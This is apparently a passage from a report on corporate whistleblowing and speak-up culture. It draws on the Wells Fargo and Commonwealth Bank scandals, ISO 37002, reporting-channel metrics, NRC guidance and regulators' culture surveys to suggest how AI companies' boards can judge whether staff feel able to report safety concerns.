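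A manager in the investigations team reported the figures in a memo and explained that staff felt they could not meet their targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The bank had also been losing unemployment-insurance cases brought by people it had dismissed for gaming, and judges had disparaged its incentives. Two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by changing their incentive schemes. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its targets and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

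The memo went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several managers in the Community Bank. The directors' lawyers found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. That December, a task force on gaming sent Tolstedt a memorandum about its work, but left out the contents of the August memo. The bank concentrated on training staff and on catching and dismissing those who cheated.

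### The 700 complaints of 2010

In 2004 Wells Fargo set up the EthicsLine, which staff could use by phone or online to report suspected misconduct. On 13 January 2010, OCC examiners asked Tolstedt about some 700 complaints of gaming. Employees had made these complaints to the bank, though people sometimes describe them as whistleblower reports to the regulator. Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general, puts the number for 2009 at 667.

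Tolstedt replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. This answer was not absurd, since Stubben and Welch later linked active reporting to fewer lawsuits.

But the examiners could test her answer, because the bank's reports also showed how the cases ended. In 2009, 242 people resigned or lost their jobs over gaming, or 36 for every 100 cases. The ratio was about 33 per 100 in both 2000 and 2004, even though the number of cases grew more than tenfold between those years. If staff had only become more willing to report trivial matters, the ratio should have fallen. An open culture might explain why the bank heard about so much cheating, but not why so much occurred.

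The OCC review found no evidence that examiners asked the bank to analyse the cause of the sales complaints. Later in 2010 they read 14 EthicsLine reports on various subjects and concluded that the bank had handled them properly. This sample tested how well the channel worked, but was too small and mixed to show what hundreds of sales complaints had in common. That year the examiners also noted that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal. They planned a 66-day review of incentive pay below executive level for July 2011, then replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank's own auditors covered pay. They did not assess the bank's oversight of sales practices until 2015.

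### What each department knew

Allegations of sales misconduct at Wells Fargo rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The bank had grown through its merger with Wachovia, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled, and the resulting dismissals and resignations per employee quadrupled.

Several departments at head office saw part of this, and the Wells Fargo report describes how each dealt with its own part:

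- The employment lawyers advised on dismissals and watched the cost of lawsuits, which was low. In 2011, 13 dismissed employees of a California branch wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that managers had condoned their conduct and that it was happening across the Community Bank. Some of the lawyers recognised sales pressure as a root cause, but the department still tended to see gaming as a matter of bonuses that did not affect customers.
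- The auditors rated the bank's detection of misconduct "Effective" because it was finding offenders and dismissing them. They judged the incentive plans mainly from the documents, without interviewing bankers. They also rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014.
- The head of human resources received figures in February 2013 showing 1,142 dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct in the previous year. She did not recall reading them in detail.

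In July 2012 the head of corporate security, Michael Bacon, emailed senior auditors about a spike in serious cases. One auditor assumed Bacon was following up on the spike, partly because Bacon had written that project teams were analysing the causes.

Some managers in the Community Bank saw the connection. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, in 2012 that the targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt then told her to stop talking to him and to "toe the line". Loughlin thought the order was ridiculous, but he had no authority over the Community Bank. The Community Bank's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and complained that Bacon's reports for the board's audit committee made the problem sound much worse than it was.

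The Community Bank also controlled the attempts to find the cause. A project team that began work in 2011 recommended that the bank stop raising sales targets, but it led mainly to more training and monitoring. The targets for 2013 were slightly lower but still unattainable. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the misconduct in October 2013, Matthew Raphaelson, the executive responsible for the targets, led another team that looked into the causes and possible remedies.

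### How good news hid the problem

In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, roughly 1% of its staff, for sales misconduct. He took this to mean that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the figure counted only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five, for example, 5% of staff would have cheated that year. The bank also dismissed a different 1% each year, so the share of employees who had cheated at some point was higher still.

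Good customer surveys, staff surveys and financial results also reassured Stumpf. Some employees had tampered with the customer surveys by entering false phone numbers, so that the bank could not reach customers who might give a poor score. In one branch, at least 192 numbers were deleted as a result.

The bank's sales results were also a poor test of whether staff were behaving honestly, because they would have been almost the same without the questionable accounts. The directors' consultants recalculated the average number of products per household, which was about six, after excluding accounts that customers had never used and those that staff might have opened or funded without permission. This lowered the average by no more than 0.04 in any quarter.

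### What the directors heard

The two reviews give different impressions of what the board knew before 2014. According to the OCC, reports to the board had shown since 2005 that sales misconduct accounted for the most EthicsLine cases and dismissals. According to the directors' investigation, nobody had identified it to them as a noteworthy risk. These accounts can both be true, because the audit committee's quarterly report was 50 to 150 pages long and listed sales cases alongside others such as embezzlement and expense fraud. The executive overview of the committee's papers mentioned sales cases only twice. Still, directors who had the figures could have asked why sales misconduct was repeatedly the largest category.

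Wells Fargo management first listed sales practices as a high risk in early 2014, then lowered the rating to medium in February 2015. Two months later, Tolstedt told the Risk Committee that EthicsLine allegations about sales had fallen by 10% in 2014. The Community Bank had suspended its active monitoring for violations from late 2013 into early 2014, which may have helped reduce the wider count of allegations. Some of the improvement was probably real, because customers were also funding a larger share of their new accounts.

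The Risk Committee found her presentation superficial. After Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, the committee asked how many people the Community Bank had dismissed. A draft answer said about 1%, but that figure was removed during a conference call between Community Bank managers and lawyers. Every participant the investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of investigations had defended his data, which showed 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

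The directors heard instead that the bank had dismissed 230 people after an investigation that began in Southern California. That was less than a tenth of the total for the two years, and the directors concluded that the problem was largely local. The audit committee received accurate annual figures in May 2016. In September the board learned from a regulator's settlement that about 5,300 people had lost their jobs since January 2011.

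### Whether the bank punished people who spoke up

The directors' lawyers reported finding no pattern of retaliation against staff who complained about sales pressure, but described their review as limited and unfinished. They read ten case files in full and approached 11 former employees, three of whom agreed to talk.

The bank's outside employment lawyers looked at 885 more people. Most of the report's criteria for this group cover employees who gave their names to the EthicsLine and faced disciplinary action within a year. The rest cover employees who told the media that the bank had retaliated against them. Eight files raised concerns, which the directors' lawyers were still checking. A search like this can easily miss retaliation, because a manager who punishes someone for a complaint is unlikely to write down the motive. It also leaves out anonymous callers whose managers guessed who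 they were. The US Department of Labor has found in favour of individual Wells Fargo employees who alleged retaliation.

### The Commonwealth Bank

In 2008 employees of the Commonwealth Bank's financial-planning business warned the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial advice, about misconduct by one of its planners. The regulator took more than a year to act. In 2016 the former chief medical officer of the bank's life insurer publicly criticised its handling of claims, after first raising his concerns internally.

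The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, set up an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank. The inquiry reported in 2018 that long financial success had made the bank complacent about risks that did not show up in its accounts. It found that the bank had been slow to learn from complaints, and that its board had not challenged executives enough or insisted on adequate reports on these risks. The authority then required the bank to hold extra capital, so the failings cost shareholders money even though the bank was profitable.

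### Where the warnings stopped

| Where | What had arrived | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's auditors, lawyers and Community Bank managers, 2004 | A memo blaming sales targets for the cheating | Nobody is known to have passed it up |
| The OCC, 2010 | About 700 complaints of gaming | Examiners accepted that they reflected a healthy culture |
| Head-office departments, 2011–2013 | Rising allegations and about 1,000 departures a year | Each department dealt with its own part |
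| The Community Bank's leaders, 2011–2014 | Advice to stop raising targets | The people responsible for the targets made only small changes |
| The chief executive, 2013 | A dismissal rate of 1% | He took it as proof that 99% were honest |
| Wells Fargo's board, 2005–2013 | Complaint figures in long reports | Nobody flagged them as important, and directors did not pursue them |
| Wells Fargo's Risk Committee, 2015 | 230 dismissals, after it had asked for the total | The Community Bank had the total but left it out |
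| The Australian securities regulator, 2008 | A warning from Commonwealth Bank planners | It took more than a year to act |

Most of these failures did not require concealment. At Wells Fargo, warnings had circulated for years before the clearest attempts to withhold information, which were Tolstedt's order to Stevens and the removal of the dismissal figures. It would have helped to make someone outside the Community Bank responsible for adding up the cases and asking what caused them. A rule against suppressing reports would not have brought the 2004 memo to the board, because its recipients had no duty to send it there.

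### What people could have seen at the time

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. We know about them because they preceded scandals, and investigators with millions of documents can pick out the emails that proved right. Nobody has counted the banks where staff complained about sales pressure and no scandal followed, so we cannot estimate from these two cases how often such complaints are false alarms.

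Wells Fargo also received many complaints, including 1,783 EthicsLine reports of all kinds from staff in the second quarter of 2010. At that rate, a bank with about 200,000 employees would receive around 36 reports a year per 1,000 staff. That is not far above the 31 that NAVEX found across its recent clients, so the total gave little reason for alarm.

The examiners had some reasonable excuses, which Treasury OIG records. They were short of staff, and serious orders against the bank over money laundering and mortgages took up much of their time. Banks rarely fail because of deposit accounts, so the examiners considered sales practices a low risk. When the bank told them in January 2014 about 30 dismissals, the number seemed trivial among 200,000 employees. They also said their plans were hard to change, but the OCC's handbook allowed updates during the year and advised some testing even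 in low-risk areas.

Three features of the information available in 2010 suggest that it justified a closer look, even if nobody could have predicted the scandal.

Gaming was the most common subject of EthicsLine reports in the OCC's assessments for 2010, 2011 and 2012, as it had been in the bank's reports since 2005. This ranking alone would be weak evidence, because some category always has to come first, but it is much stronger evidence when hundreds of the cases each year end with someone losing their job.

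Evidence of the same problem also came independently from employees in many places, judges in unemployment cases and the bank's account records. This made it stronger than twenty complaints from one branch, which might reflect a single quarrel. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. This measure did not depend on whether staff dared to complain, which makes it the bank's nearest equivalent to the patient records that American hospital inspectors used. It was imperfect, since customers can have innocent reasons for not using an account and staff could fake the funding.

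Finally, there were signs that the sales targets were a common cause. The 2004 memo had already named them and cited two banks that had reduced dismissals by changing their incentives. Every January, a sales campaign raised the daily targets, and in every year from 2008, customers funded a smaller share of the accounts opened that month than in an average month. The directors' consultants worked this out only afterwards, but the bank was already tracking the funding rate. The pattern would not have proved that the targets were to blame, because customers might behave differently after Christmas for other reasons, but it would have been a good reason to try a January without the targets.

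In 2010 nobody could have known how far the misconduct would spread. Wells Fargo began to focus on simulated funding only in 2013, and its managers did not recognise until 2015 that the practice could cost customers money in fees. But a director who saw the evidence together would have had good grounds to order an independent inquiry into the sales targets. The inquiry could have started with a hundred files on dismissed employees, which would have taken little effort to read. The directors' lawyers eventually read 1,341 files on people who had left over sales misconduct, and found that employees frequently blamed sales pressure.

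An AI company that receives a dozen safety reports a year will not have a long series of figures like Wells Fargo's, but it can still look for independent sources and a common cause in a handful of reports. If three teams that rarely work together each report a skipped test and blame the same release deadline, the board has more reason to investigate the deadline than if three people from one team had complained about it after the same meeting.

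## Measuring whether a reporting channel works

A reporting channel's own records can help a board interpret a low number of reports. They show, for example, how many people give their names, how their cases end and how long they wait for an answer. If several of these measures get worse while reports fall, the fall is more likely to reflect staff's fear of reporting than a safer company.

### What ISO 37002 recommends

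The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for reporting channels, ISO 37002. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) divides the work into four steps:

1. The company receives reports, which people can make in speech, in writing or electronically.
2. It assesses each report, considering how likely and how severe the harm is and whether anyone might retaliate against the reporter.
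3. It addresses the report by looking into the facts, while protecting both the reporter and the person accused.
4. It concludes the case.

ISO defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, including harm that has not happened yet. The tester's worry about the virus result would therefore qualify even if nobody had broken a rule. ISO's term for retaliation and similar treatment, "detrimental conduct", also covers a company's failure to take reasonable care to protect a reporter.

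ISO 37002 is guidance, and its recommendations use the verb "should", according to PECB's *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*. Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* explains that companies can be certified to ISO's anti-bribery standard but not to ISO 37002. An AI company that claims to follow ISO 37002 may well be doing so, but it can't prove this with a certificate.

The standard's chapter on performance evaluation covers indicators, the information behind them, internal audits and management reviews. Each company still has to decide what to measure, who will measure it and when. In its guide *Does your whistleblowing programme actually work?*, the software vendor Speeki expects most companies to include the number of reports and the time taken to review them. These are easy to measure, but a company whose staff are too frightened to report could do well on both.

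*Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, has a much fuller list. Its 74 indicators cover reports, retaliation, staff awareness and the channel's resources. A board would not want to see all 74, but a smaller set can cover the main ways a channel fails.

### Ten measures and their formulas

| Measure | Formula | Healthy sign | How it can mislead |
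|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports ÷ average headcount × 100 | A steady rate, with reports from most parts of the company | A fall can come from fear as well as safety |
| Anonymous share | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | A gradual fall while named reports rise | It also falls if anonymous reporters give up |
| Substantiation rate | Cases confirmed wholly or partly ÷ closed cases | A middling rate that changes little | A high rate can mean that only people with proof dare to report, and a low one that investigations are weak |
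| Time to acknowledgement | Median days from report to first reply | A few days at most | An automatic reply gets a perfect score |
| Time to closure | Median days from report to closure | Short for urgent cases, with few old cases still open | It leaves out the cases that nobody has closed |
| Anonymous return rate | Anonymous reporters who log back in ÷ anonymous reports | Most come back and answer questions | Some come back only because nobody has replied |
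| Retaliation claims | Claims ÷ reports × 100 | Few claims, in a company where staff would dare to make one | People who fear more retaliation do not complain |
| Reporter satisfaction | Satisfied reporters ÷ reporters who answered | High even among people whose reports the company did not confirm | The unhappiest may have left or may not answer |
| Awareness | Staff who know which channel to use ÷ staff asked | High in every team | Staff can know about a channel and not trust it |
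| Outside-to-inside ratio | Complaints to outside bodies ÷ internal reports | Low and steady | The company may not know about many outside complaints |

The formulas work only if the company counts reports the same way every year. Nowers and Terracol advise counting repeated reports by one person about the same matter as one report. They also keep two totals, one for everything that arrives and one for reports within the channel's scope. At Anthropic, for example, the first total would include any report that the safety framework itself was too weak.

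Anonymous reports also need a clear definition. ISO distinguishes them from confidential reports, in which the recipient knows who the reporter is but shares the name only with people who need it. A confidential reporter trusts at least one person at the company, so counting these reports as anonymous would make trust look lower than it is. Nowers and Terracol also suggest recording how the company learned an anonymous reporter's identity. It is a good sign if reporters choose to reveal themselves during the case, and a very bad one if someone handling the report leaks their names.

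If few anonymous reporters log back in to answer questions, investigators have only the original message to work with, and that alone may lower the substantiation rate.

The median time to closure can be short even when the most serious cases stay open. Suppose a company receives ten reports, closes eight simple ones in five days each and leaves two serious ones open for a year. Its median time to closure is five days. The board should also see how many cases are open and how old they are. The EU Directive's limits of seven days for acknowledgement and three months for feedback are a reasonable minimum standard, though three months is much too long for a report about a release two weeks away.

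Where a substantiation rate has no clear meaning, as with OpenAI's reviews of safety concerns, a company could record whether each concern led it to change anything. Nowers and Terracol recommend counting corrections to policies or controls even if the investigation found no wrongdoing.

Retaliation claims often go to a separate grievance system in human resources, so the compliance team's count may omit them. Retaliation can also happen long after a case has closed, for instance at the next performance review. Nowers and Terracol advise asking people who complained of retaliation about their experience when the case closes and, where possible, again after six months or a year. It would make sense to follow up with everyone who reports a concern in the same way. Nowers and Terracol also suggest asking people who used the channel whether they would recommend it to a colleague, which is probably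 more revealing than asking if they were satisfied.

A short quiz tests awareness better than asking staff if they know the channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* proposes that 90% of a random sample of employees should answer 80% of a set of nontrivial questions correctly. The sample would have to be fairly large. If exactly 90% of a company's staff could pass, a sample of 50 would still miss the target about 38% of the time. The initiative says its own survey and published accounts show that insiders at AI companies are consistently unaware of their rights and internal channels. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about them.

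### Benchmarks from hotline vendors

The main benchmarks come from NAVEX's data on its own clients. According to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record. The rate for all clients' employees combined was about twice as high, because organisations with very high rates raise the overall figure but hardly affect the median.

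The median substantiation rate was 44%, down from a record 46% the year before, and the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. Companies confirmed only 16% of retaliation claims. Some of the other claims were no doubt mistaken, but a manager's motive is hard to prove, and the company is judging its own conduct. NAVEX warns boards that a low number of retaliation reports does not necessarily mean the risk of retaliation is low.

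For the anonymous share, Safecall (2026), another vendor, gives 56% of all cases.

These figures cover only organisations that pay for a hotline, and NAVEX's sample is further limited to 4,052 customers that received 10 or more reports in 2025 (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*). An organisation with fewer than about 600 employees can be in the sample only if its rate is above the median, since 10 reports from 600 people is already 1.67 per 100. A lower rate is therefore not by itself a reason for a small AI company to worry.

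NAVEX (2025) found that organisations with headquarters in North America received more than twice as many reports as those in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Europe's rate rose from 0.49 reports per 100 employees in 2023 to 0.67 in 2024. Companies that track reports from every route, including those made outside the hotline and web form, also record considerably more than companies that track only some routes. A company could therefore raise its rate towards the median just by keeping better records.

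Differences in subject matter limit the comparison most. Workplace conduct is the largest category of reports in NAVEX's data, and the substantiation rate varies widely by type of complaint, reaching 83% for imminent threats to people, animals or property. An AI company can use the benchmarks to check whether its hotline receives unusually few reports overall, but they don't show how many reports about model safety it should expect.

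### How the US nuclear regulator compares internal and external concerns

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has worked on this problem since the 1990s. It expects each licensee to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. Its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests ways to do this. The guidance is not legally binding, although NRC regulations do prohibit retaliation. An NRC page last updated in December 2025 still directs companies to the guidance.

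The NRC suggests that licensees follow several trends:

- the number of allegations that reach the NRC, compared with the number of concerns that staff raise internally;
- the percentage of concerns that are anonymous;
- retaliation claims made to the NRC, compared with those made internally;
- the share of serious problems that staff found themselves, as opposed to those that outside bodies found or that came to light on their own;
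- the backlog of concerns and how old they are.

The NRC adds that no single indicator is enough to identify a weakness and that no absolute number shows that an environment is unhealthy. It based the guidance on inspections of troubled sites, reviews of successful programmes and discussions with people in the industry. This experience is useful, but nobody has used it to show that these trends predict accidents.

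Workers can take a concern straight to the NRC, and the guidance suggests that companies mention this right in their policies, so an external complaint is not an act of disloyalty. A licensee should worry if external complaints rise while internal ones fall, since this suggests that people still have concerns but no longer want to bring them to management. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the NRC warns a plant's owner of a possible "chilled work environment" when workers tell the agency that they are reluctant to report problems or have suffered retaliation.

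The guidance also covers fear that spreads among staff even when no one has retaliated. Before a company disciplines someone who has raised a concern, senior managers can check whether the discipline is connected to the concern. Even if the decision is legitimate, they should consider whether colleagues will see it as punishment for speaking up, and perhaps delay it or explain the reasons.

AI companies would find the comparison with external complaints harder. The NRC gives large licensees figures on the allegations about them, whereas California's Attorney General will publish only aggregated information. An AI company may know of an outside complaint only if the authority contacts it or the press reports it, so a ratio based on known complaints will usually be too low.

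The comparison of who finds serious problems could transfer more easily. Suppose an AI company learns of 20 serious faults in its models in a year. Staff reported 12 of them (60%), outside evaluators found five, and three came to light only when something went wrong. If the staff share fell to 30% the next year, the board would have reason to ask whether staff had missed the other faults or had noticed them and kept quiet.

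### An example with 4,000 staff

A hypothetical AI company has 4,000 employees in each of two years. All its reporting figures get worse except the number of anonymous reports, which stays the same.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Anonymous reports | 24 (40%) | 24 (80%) |
| Named reports | 36 | 6 |
| Substantiated cases | 20 of 50 closed (40%) | 5 of 25 closed (20%) |
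| Known outside complaints | 3 | 9 |
| Outside complaints per internal report | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A manager could present this as good news: reports have halved, and four in five have no substance. Benchmarking might not reveal the problem either, since if the company were based in Europe, its 0.75 reports per 100 employees in year two would be slightly above the European figure for 2024.

The number of named reports is more informative. It fell from 36 to six, while anonymous reports stayed at 24. If the company simply had half as many problems, both kinds should have halved, to about 18 named and 12 anonymous. Staff apparently still had concerns but had become much less willing to sign them. If reports arrive independently and the underlying rate of named reports had not changed, a fall this steep would happen less than once in 100,000 such comparisons.

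The other changes are weaker evidence than they look. The anonymous share doubled only because named reports fell, so it isn't a separate warning. The ratio of outside complaints to internal reports would have doubled to 0.10 even if outside complaints had stayed at three. Their rise from three to nine could also be due to chance, which alone would produce a shift at least that large about 7% of the time.

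The fall in the substantiation rate is about equally likely to be due to chance, and part of it may come from the larger share of anonymous reports. Suppose investigators confirm half of named reports and a quarter of anonymous ones, because they can question a named reporter more easily. If they close both kinds at the same pace, the overall rate would be 40% in year one and 30% in year two, so the change in mix would explain half of the fall. The rest might be because investigators had become less thorough, or because reporters were leaving out details that could identify them.

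The company also seems to be getting slower at closing cases. If it had no open cases at the start, it had 10 at the end of year one and 15 at the end of year two, although it received half as many reports in the second year.

Taken together, the figures point to lost trust, but there are innocent explanations that the company should check:

- Managers may be settling more concerns in conversation. This fits the figures best, because people who are willing to give their names are probably also the most willing to talk to a manager. Notes from release reviews and managers' own records should then contain many of the missing concerns.
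- The company may have moved some complaints, such as disputes over pay, to another system. It can recount both years under one definition.
- A single event may have inflated the first year. If 20 people signed separate reports about one release, counting events would remove most of the fall in named reports.
- A new web form may offer anonymity by default. This would explain why fewer people give their names, but anonymous reports should then have risen. Comparing each channel before and after the change would help.
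- The nine outside complaints may come from one dispute, or from a new law that made it easier to approach a regulator. The company can check the dates and subjects, and whether the people it knows about had tried to report internally first.

It can also test for lost trust directly by finding out what happened to the 36 people who gave their names in year one. Someone outside the management line could compare their ratings, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. If annual attrition is 10%, about four of the 36 would normally leave within a year, and there is less than a 1% chance that nine or more would. Nine departures would give the board a strong reason to look at each case, but they would not prove retaliation, because people may resign over the problem they reported. A staff survey could show whether people who had never filed a report had also become more reluctant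 to do so.

### Sending test reports

The NRC recommends that companies periodically evaluate whether their responses to concerns were adequate and timely. A company can go further by sending a fictional report through its own channel. An internal auditor or outside firm might pose as a tester and report that a team skipped a biological test before a release. Only the auditor and one or two directors would know the report was fictional.

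Because the auditor knows exactly what the report said, they can check how the company handled it, including how soon a person replied and whether the questions were sensible. At OpenAI, they could also see whether Compliance treated the skipped test as misconduct or as a safety concern. A security specialist could try to identify the report's author from the company's systems. The auditor could then check whether the figures management gives the board include the report, which would reveal an omission like the missing dismissals at Wells Fargo.

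A few tests can expose a fault but can't show that the channel is reliable. If it mishandles one report in five, five tests will all go well about a third of the time. The chance of every test going well falls below 5% only with 14 tests. A company that receives a dozen safety reports a year could hardly send 14 test reports, so it should choose difficult cases, such as a report that accuses a senior executive or arrives just before a release.

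Tests also take up investigators' time, and investigators who suspect that a genuine report is a test may treat it less seriously. The company should tell staff that it runs tests, but not when, leave the tests out of its published statistics, and never accuse a real person in one. Someone must also be ready to reveal the test before anyone delays a release or alerts the authorities because of it.

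A test report shows only what happens after someone submits a report. Its fictional author has no career to lose, so the company in the example could pass every test in year two even if hardly any of its staff dared to sign a report.

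## Staff surveys and the supervision of bank culture

A staff survey can reach employees who have never filed a report, so it may show whether a company receives few reports because little is wrong or because staff are afraid to speak up. Banks and insurers have more experience with these surveys than AI companies do, largely because the authorities that supervise them became interested in staff behaviour after the 2008 financial crisis.

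### How the Dutch central bank inspects behaviour

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, concluded from the financial crisis that poor governance structures had mattered less than how boards and managers behaved within them. It began inspecting behaviour and culture directly in 2010. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a book DNB published for other supervisors in 2015, reports that sceptics inside and outside DNB thought this was a job for consultants. DNB replied that its task was to protect financial stability, which a firm's behaviour could threaten.

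The inspectors include psychologists, lawyers and specialists in organisational change. FINSIA, a professional body for people who work in finance, reported that a team of 13 had made 100 assessments in eight years. When they inspect a board, they choose one major decision, such as a merger, and find out how the directors reached it:

1. They read the minutes and other papers on the decision.
2. Each board member completes a self-assessment. Some have sent in a CV instead, or a letter saying that they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists.
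3. They interview board members and some staff about what people did and why. On one board, the word "respect" came up so often that the inspectors asked every member what it meant. They concluded that the members were still too polite to criticise each other plainly, and treated this as a risk.
4. They may survey employees at all levels about decision-making, leadership and communication.
5. Two inspectors attend a board meeting, often late in the inspection, and note who speaks, how often and with what effect.

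DNB accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it, and colleagues who took no part in the inspection then challenge the findings. This is far more work than a survey, but it can catch things a survey would miss. For example, if staff say in a survey that the chief executive welcomes dissent, inspectors can check this by watching what happens when someone disagrees.

The inspectors then rate the board red, orange or green. A board that can't recognise its own risky behaviour is rated red, and DNB takes formal action to force quick changes. An orange rating means the risks are serious but usually haven't caused major financial trouble, so DNB explains what it expects and challenges the directors' assumptions face to face. A green rating requires no intervention.

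By 2015 DNB had made more than 50 assessments and found serious problems in the culture of over half the boards it assessed. Some chief executives dominated their colleagues, and some senior managers blocked dissent. Several board members lost their jobs as a result of the supervision. The share of boards with problems is probably higher than among all financial firms, because DNB often inspected firms it was already worried about.

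DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) looks back at inspections of 19 banks since 2015. Most had tried to improve how they made decisions. But roughly half were optimistic about their own risk culture (how their people deal with risk), and at these banks DNB saw even less critical dialogue and less room for input from control functions such as risk management. At one bank, top managers followed commercial successes closely but ignored deals that staff had blocked for good reasons, so employees concluded that success mattered more than managing risk. An AI company that celebrates every release but never recognizes a justified delay could send its testers the same message.

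DNB's approach has spread to the Single Supervisory Mechanism, through which the European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks. But DNB's chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part", because what ultimately matters is behaviour, which governance also affects.

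An outside reviewer could use the Dutch method at an AI company by choosing one release decision to examine. In the virus example, the reviewer would read the release documents, ask the tester and the manager separately what happened, and sit in on the next release meeting. People might behave better with a visitor in the room, and DNB does not draw major conclusions from a single meeting.

### Australia's survey of whole industries

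The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which ordered the inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank, also used a survey, which could reach many more people. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* describes a pilot in March and April 2021 that invited about 11,600 employees of ten general insurers to answer around 40 questions. These covered ten dimensions of risk culture, including decision-making and challenge, communication and escalation, and incentives.

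APRA sent each insurer a detailed report. For each dimension, it calculated the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with the statements, then placed the insurer in the top quarter, middle half or bottom quarter of the group. It also compared each insurer's business areas with one another and with the same areas at other insurers. A relative ranking always places some firms at the top, even if every firm is doing badly, and APRA warned that the best insurers also had room to improve.

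A larger round followed between October and December 2021. APRA invited every employee of 18 banks and similar institutions, about 165,500 people, according to its *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*. The average response rate was 42% at the five largest banks and 59% at the others, so probably fewer than 100,000 people answered. In total, APRA sent more than 230,000 invitations to staff at 61 firms over 18 months, according to Libatique's *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services*.

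Executives and other staff at the banks held similar views on whether their organisation encouraged them to escalate risk issues promptly. But executives were 8 percentage points more positive than employees who managed nobody about whether it was safe to speak up, and the gap was the same size on whether people admitted mistakes. An AI company that asked staff only whether it encourages them to raise concerns could therefore get a reassuring answer from people who would be afraid to raise them.

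Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. These staff had a closer view of what needed fixing, but they also had an interest in larger budgets. Testers at an AI company would have the same interest if asked whether testing had enough staff.

APRA surveyed the insurance sector again in 2024–25. APRA (2025) describes a new "pulse check", which firms add to their own staff surveys within a 12-month window. This spares employees another questionnaire, but they now answer the questions in their employer's survey.

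### The British and Irish surveys

In Britain, a voluntary membership body called the Banking Standards Board surveyed bank staff every year from 2016. It became the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) in 2021 and closed in 2023. The *2021 FSCB Employee Survey* (Institute of Business Ethics, 2021) reports that more than 45,000 employees of 24 banks and building societies answered 36 questions that year on nine characteristics, such as honesty, openness and accountability.

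Three of the core questions were about speaking up. In 2018, FSCB found that more than a quarter of respondents would worry about negative consequences for themselves if they raised concerns. Scores on the three questions were stable that year, after very small improvements the year before. Trust in leaders improved much more between 2016 and 2022. FSCB reports that the share of staff who thought senior leaders meant what they said rose from 62% to 73%, and the share who thought leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% to 68%.

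A study of inclusion by the Financial Services Skills Commission and the FSCB (FSSC and FSCB, 2022) found that 17% of employees worried about the consequences of raising a concern. This is much lower than the 2018 figure, but the study was not part of the annual series, and a different group of firms or a change of wording could account for much of the difference.

In the Irish Banking Culture Board's (IBCB) 2023 staff survey, the share of staff who felt they could share their opinions without fear of negative consequences had risen by seven points, but staff were not as confident about speaking up over wrongdoing. The same gap can easily arise at an AI company, where a tester may be comfortable criticising a model in a meeting but afraid to report that a manager broke the safety framework.

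### Whether the surveys predict anything

A useful survey would give low scores to the teams or firms that later get into trouble. APRA's evidence is weaker because, for most of the banks, low scores in its survey tended to match problems that its supervisors had already found. This suggests that employees and supervisors saw the same weaknesses, but not that the survey would have revealed them first.

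Later events could provide a better test. In 2024–25 APRA doubled the extra capital it required from ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, to A$1 billion because of concerns about how the bank managed non-financial risks. It also accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from ANZ over weaknesses that included risk culture. ANZ was among the large banks APRA surveyed in 2021, but APRA published the results without naming the banks, so outsiders can't check whether ANZ's employees had given it low scores.

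DNB believes that behaviour predicts financial performance to some extent. An independent consultancy evaluated DNB's supervision and reported positive reactions from experts, officials and board members of nine institutions. Their approval is useful because inspectors need people to talk openly, but it does not show that the inspected firms avoided losses.

Good staff surveys wrongly reassured Wells Fargo's chief executive, and survey answers in English hospitals were only weakly linked to reporting rates. Both findings are further reasons for caution.

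Even a well-designed test that compares teams' survey scores with the misconduct they later record could give the wrong answer. As with Edmondson's nursing units, the teams that feel safest may record the most misconduct because they report more of it. And if managers respond to a low score by fixing the problem, nothing bad happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. Researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on staff reports, such as customer losses, and a record of what managers did after each survey.

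Until there is such evidence for AI companies, their boards should use a survey to decide where to look. APRA similarly considers survey results alone insufficient to judge a firm's risk culture, and combines them with breach reports and other supervisory information.

### What distorts the answers, and what can be done

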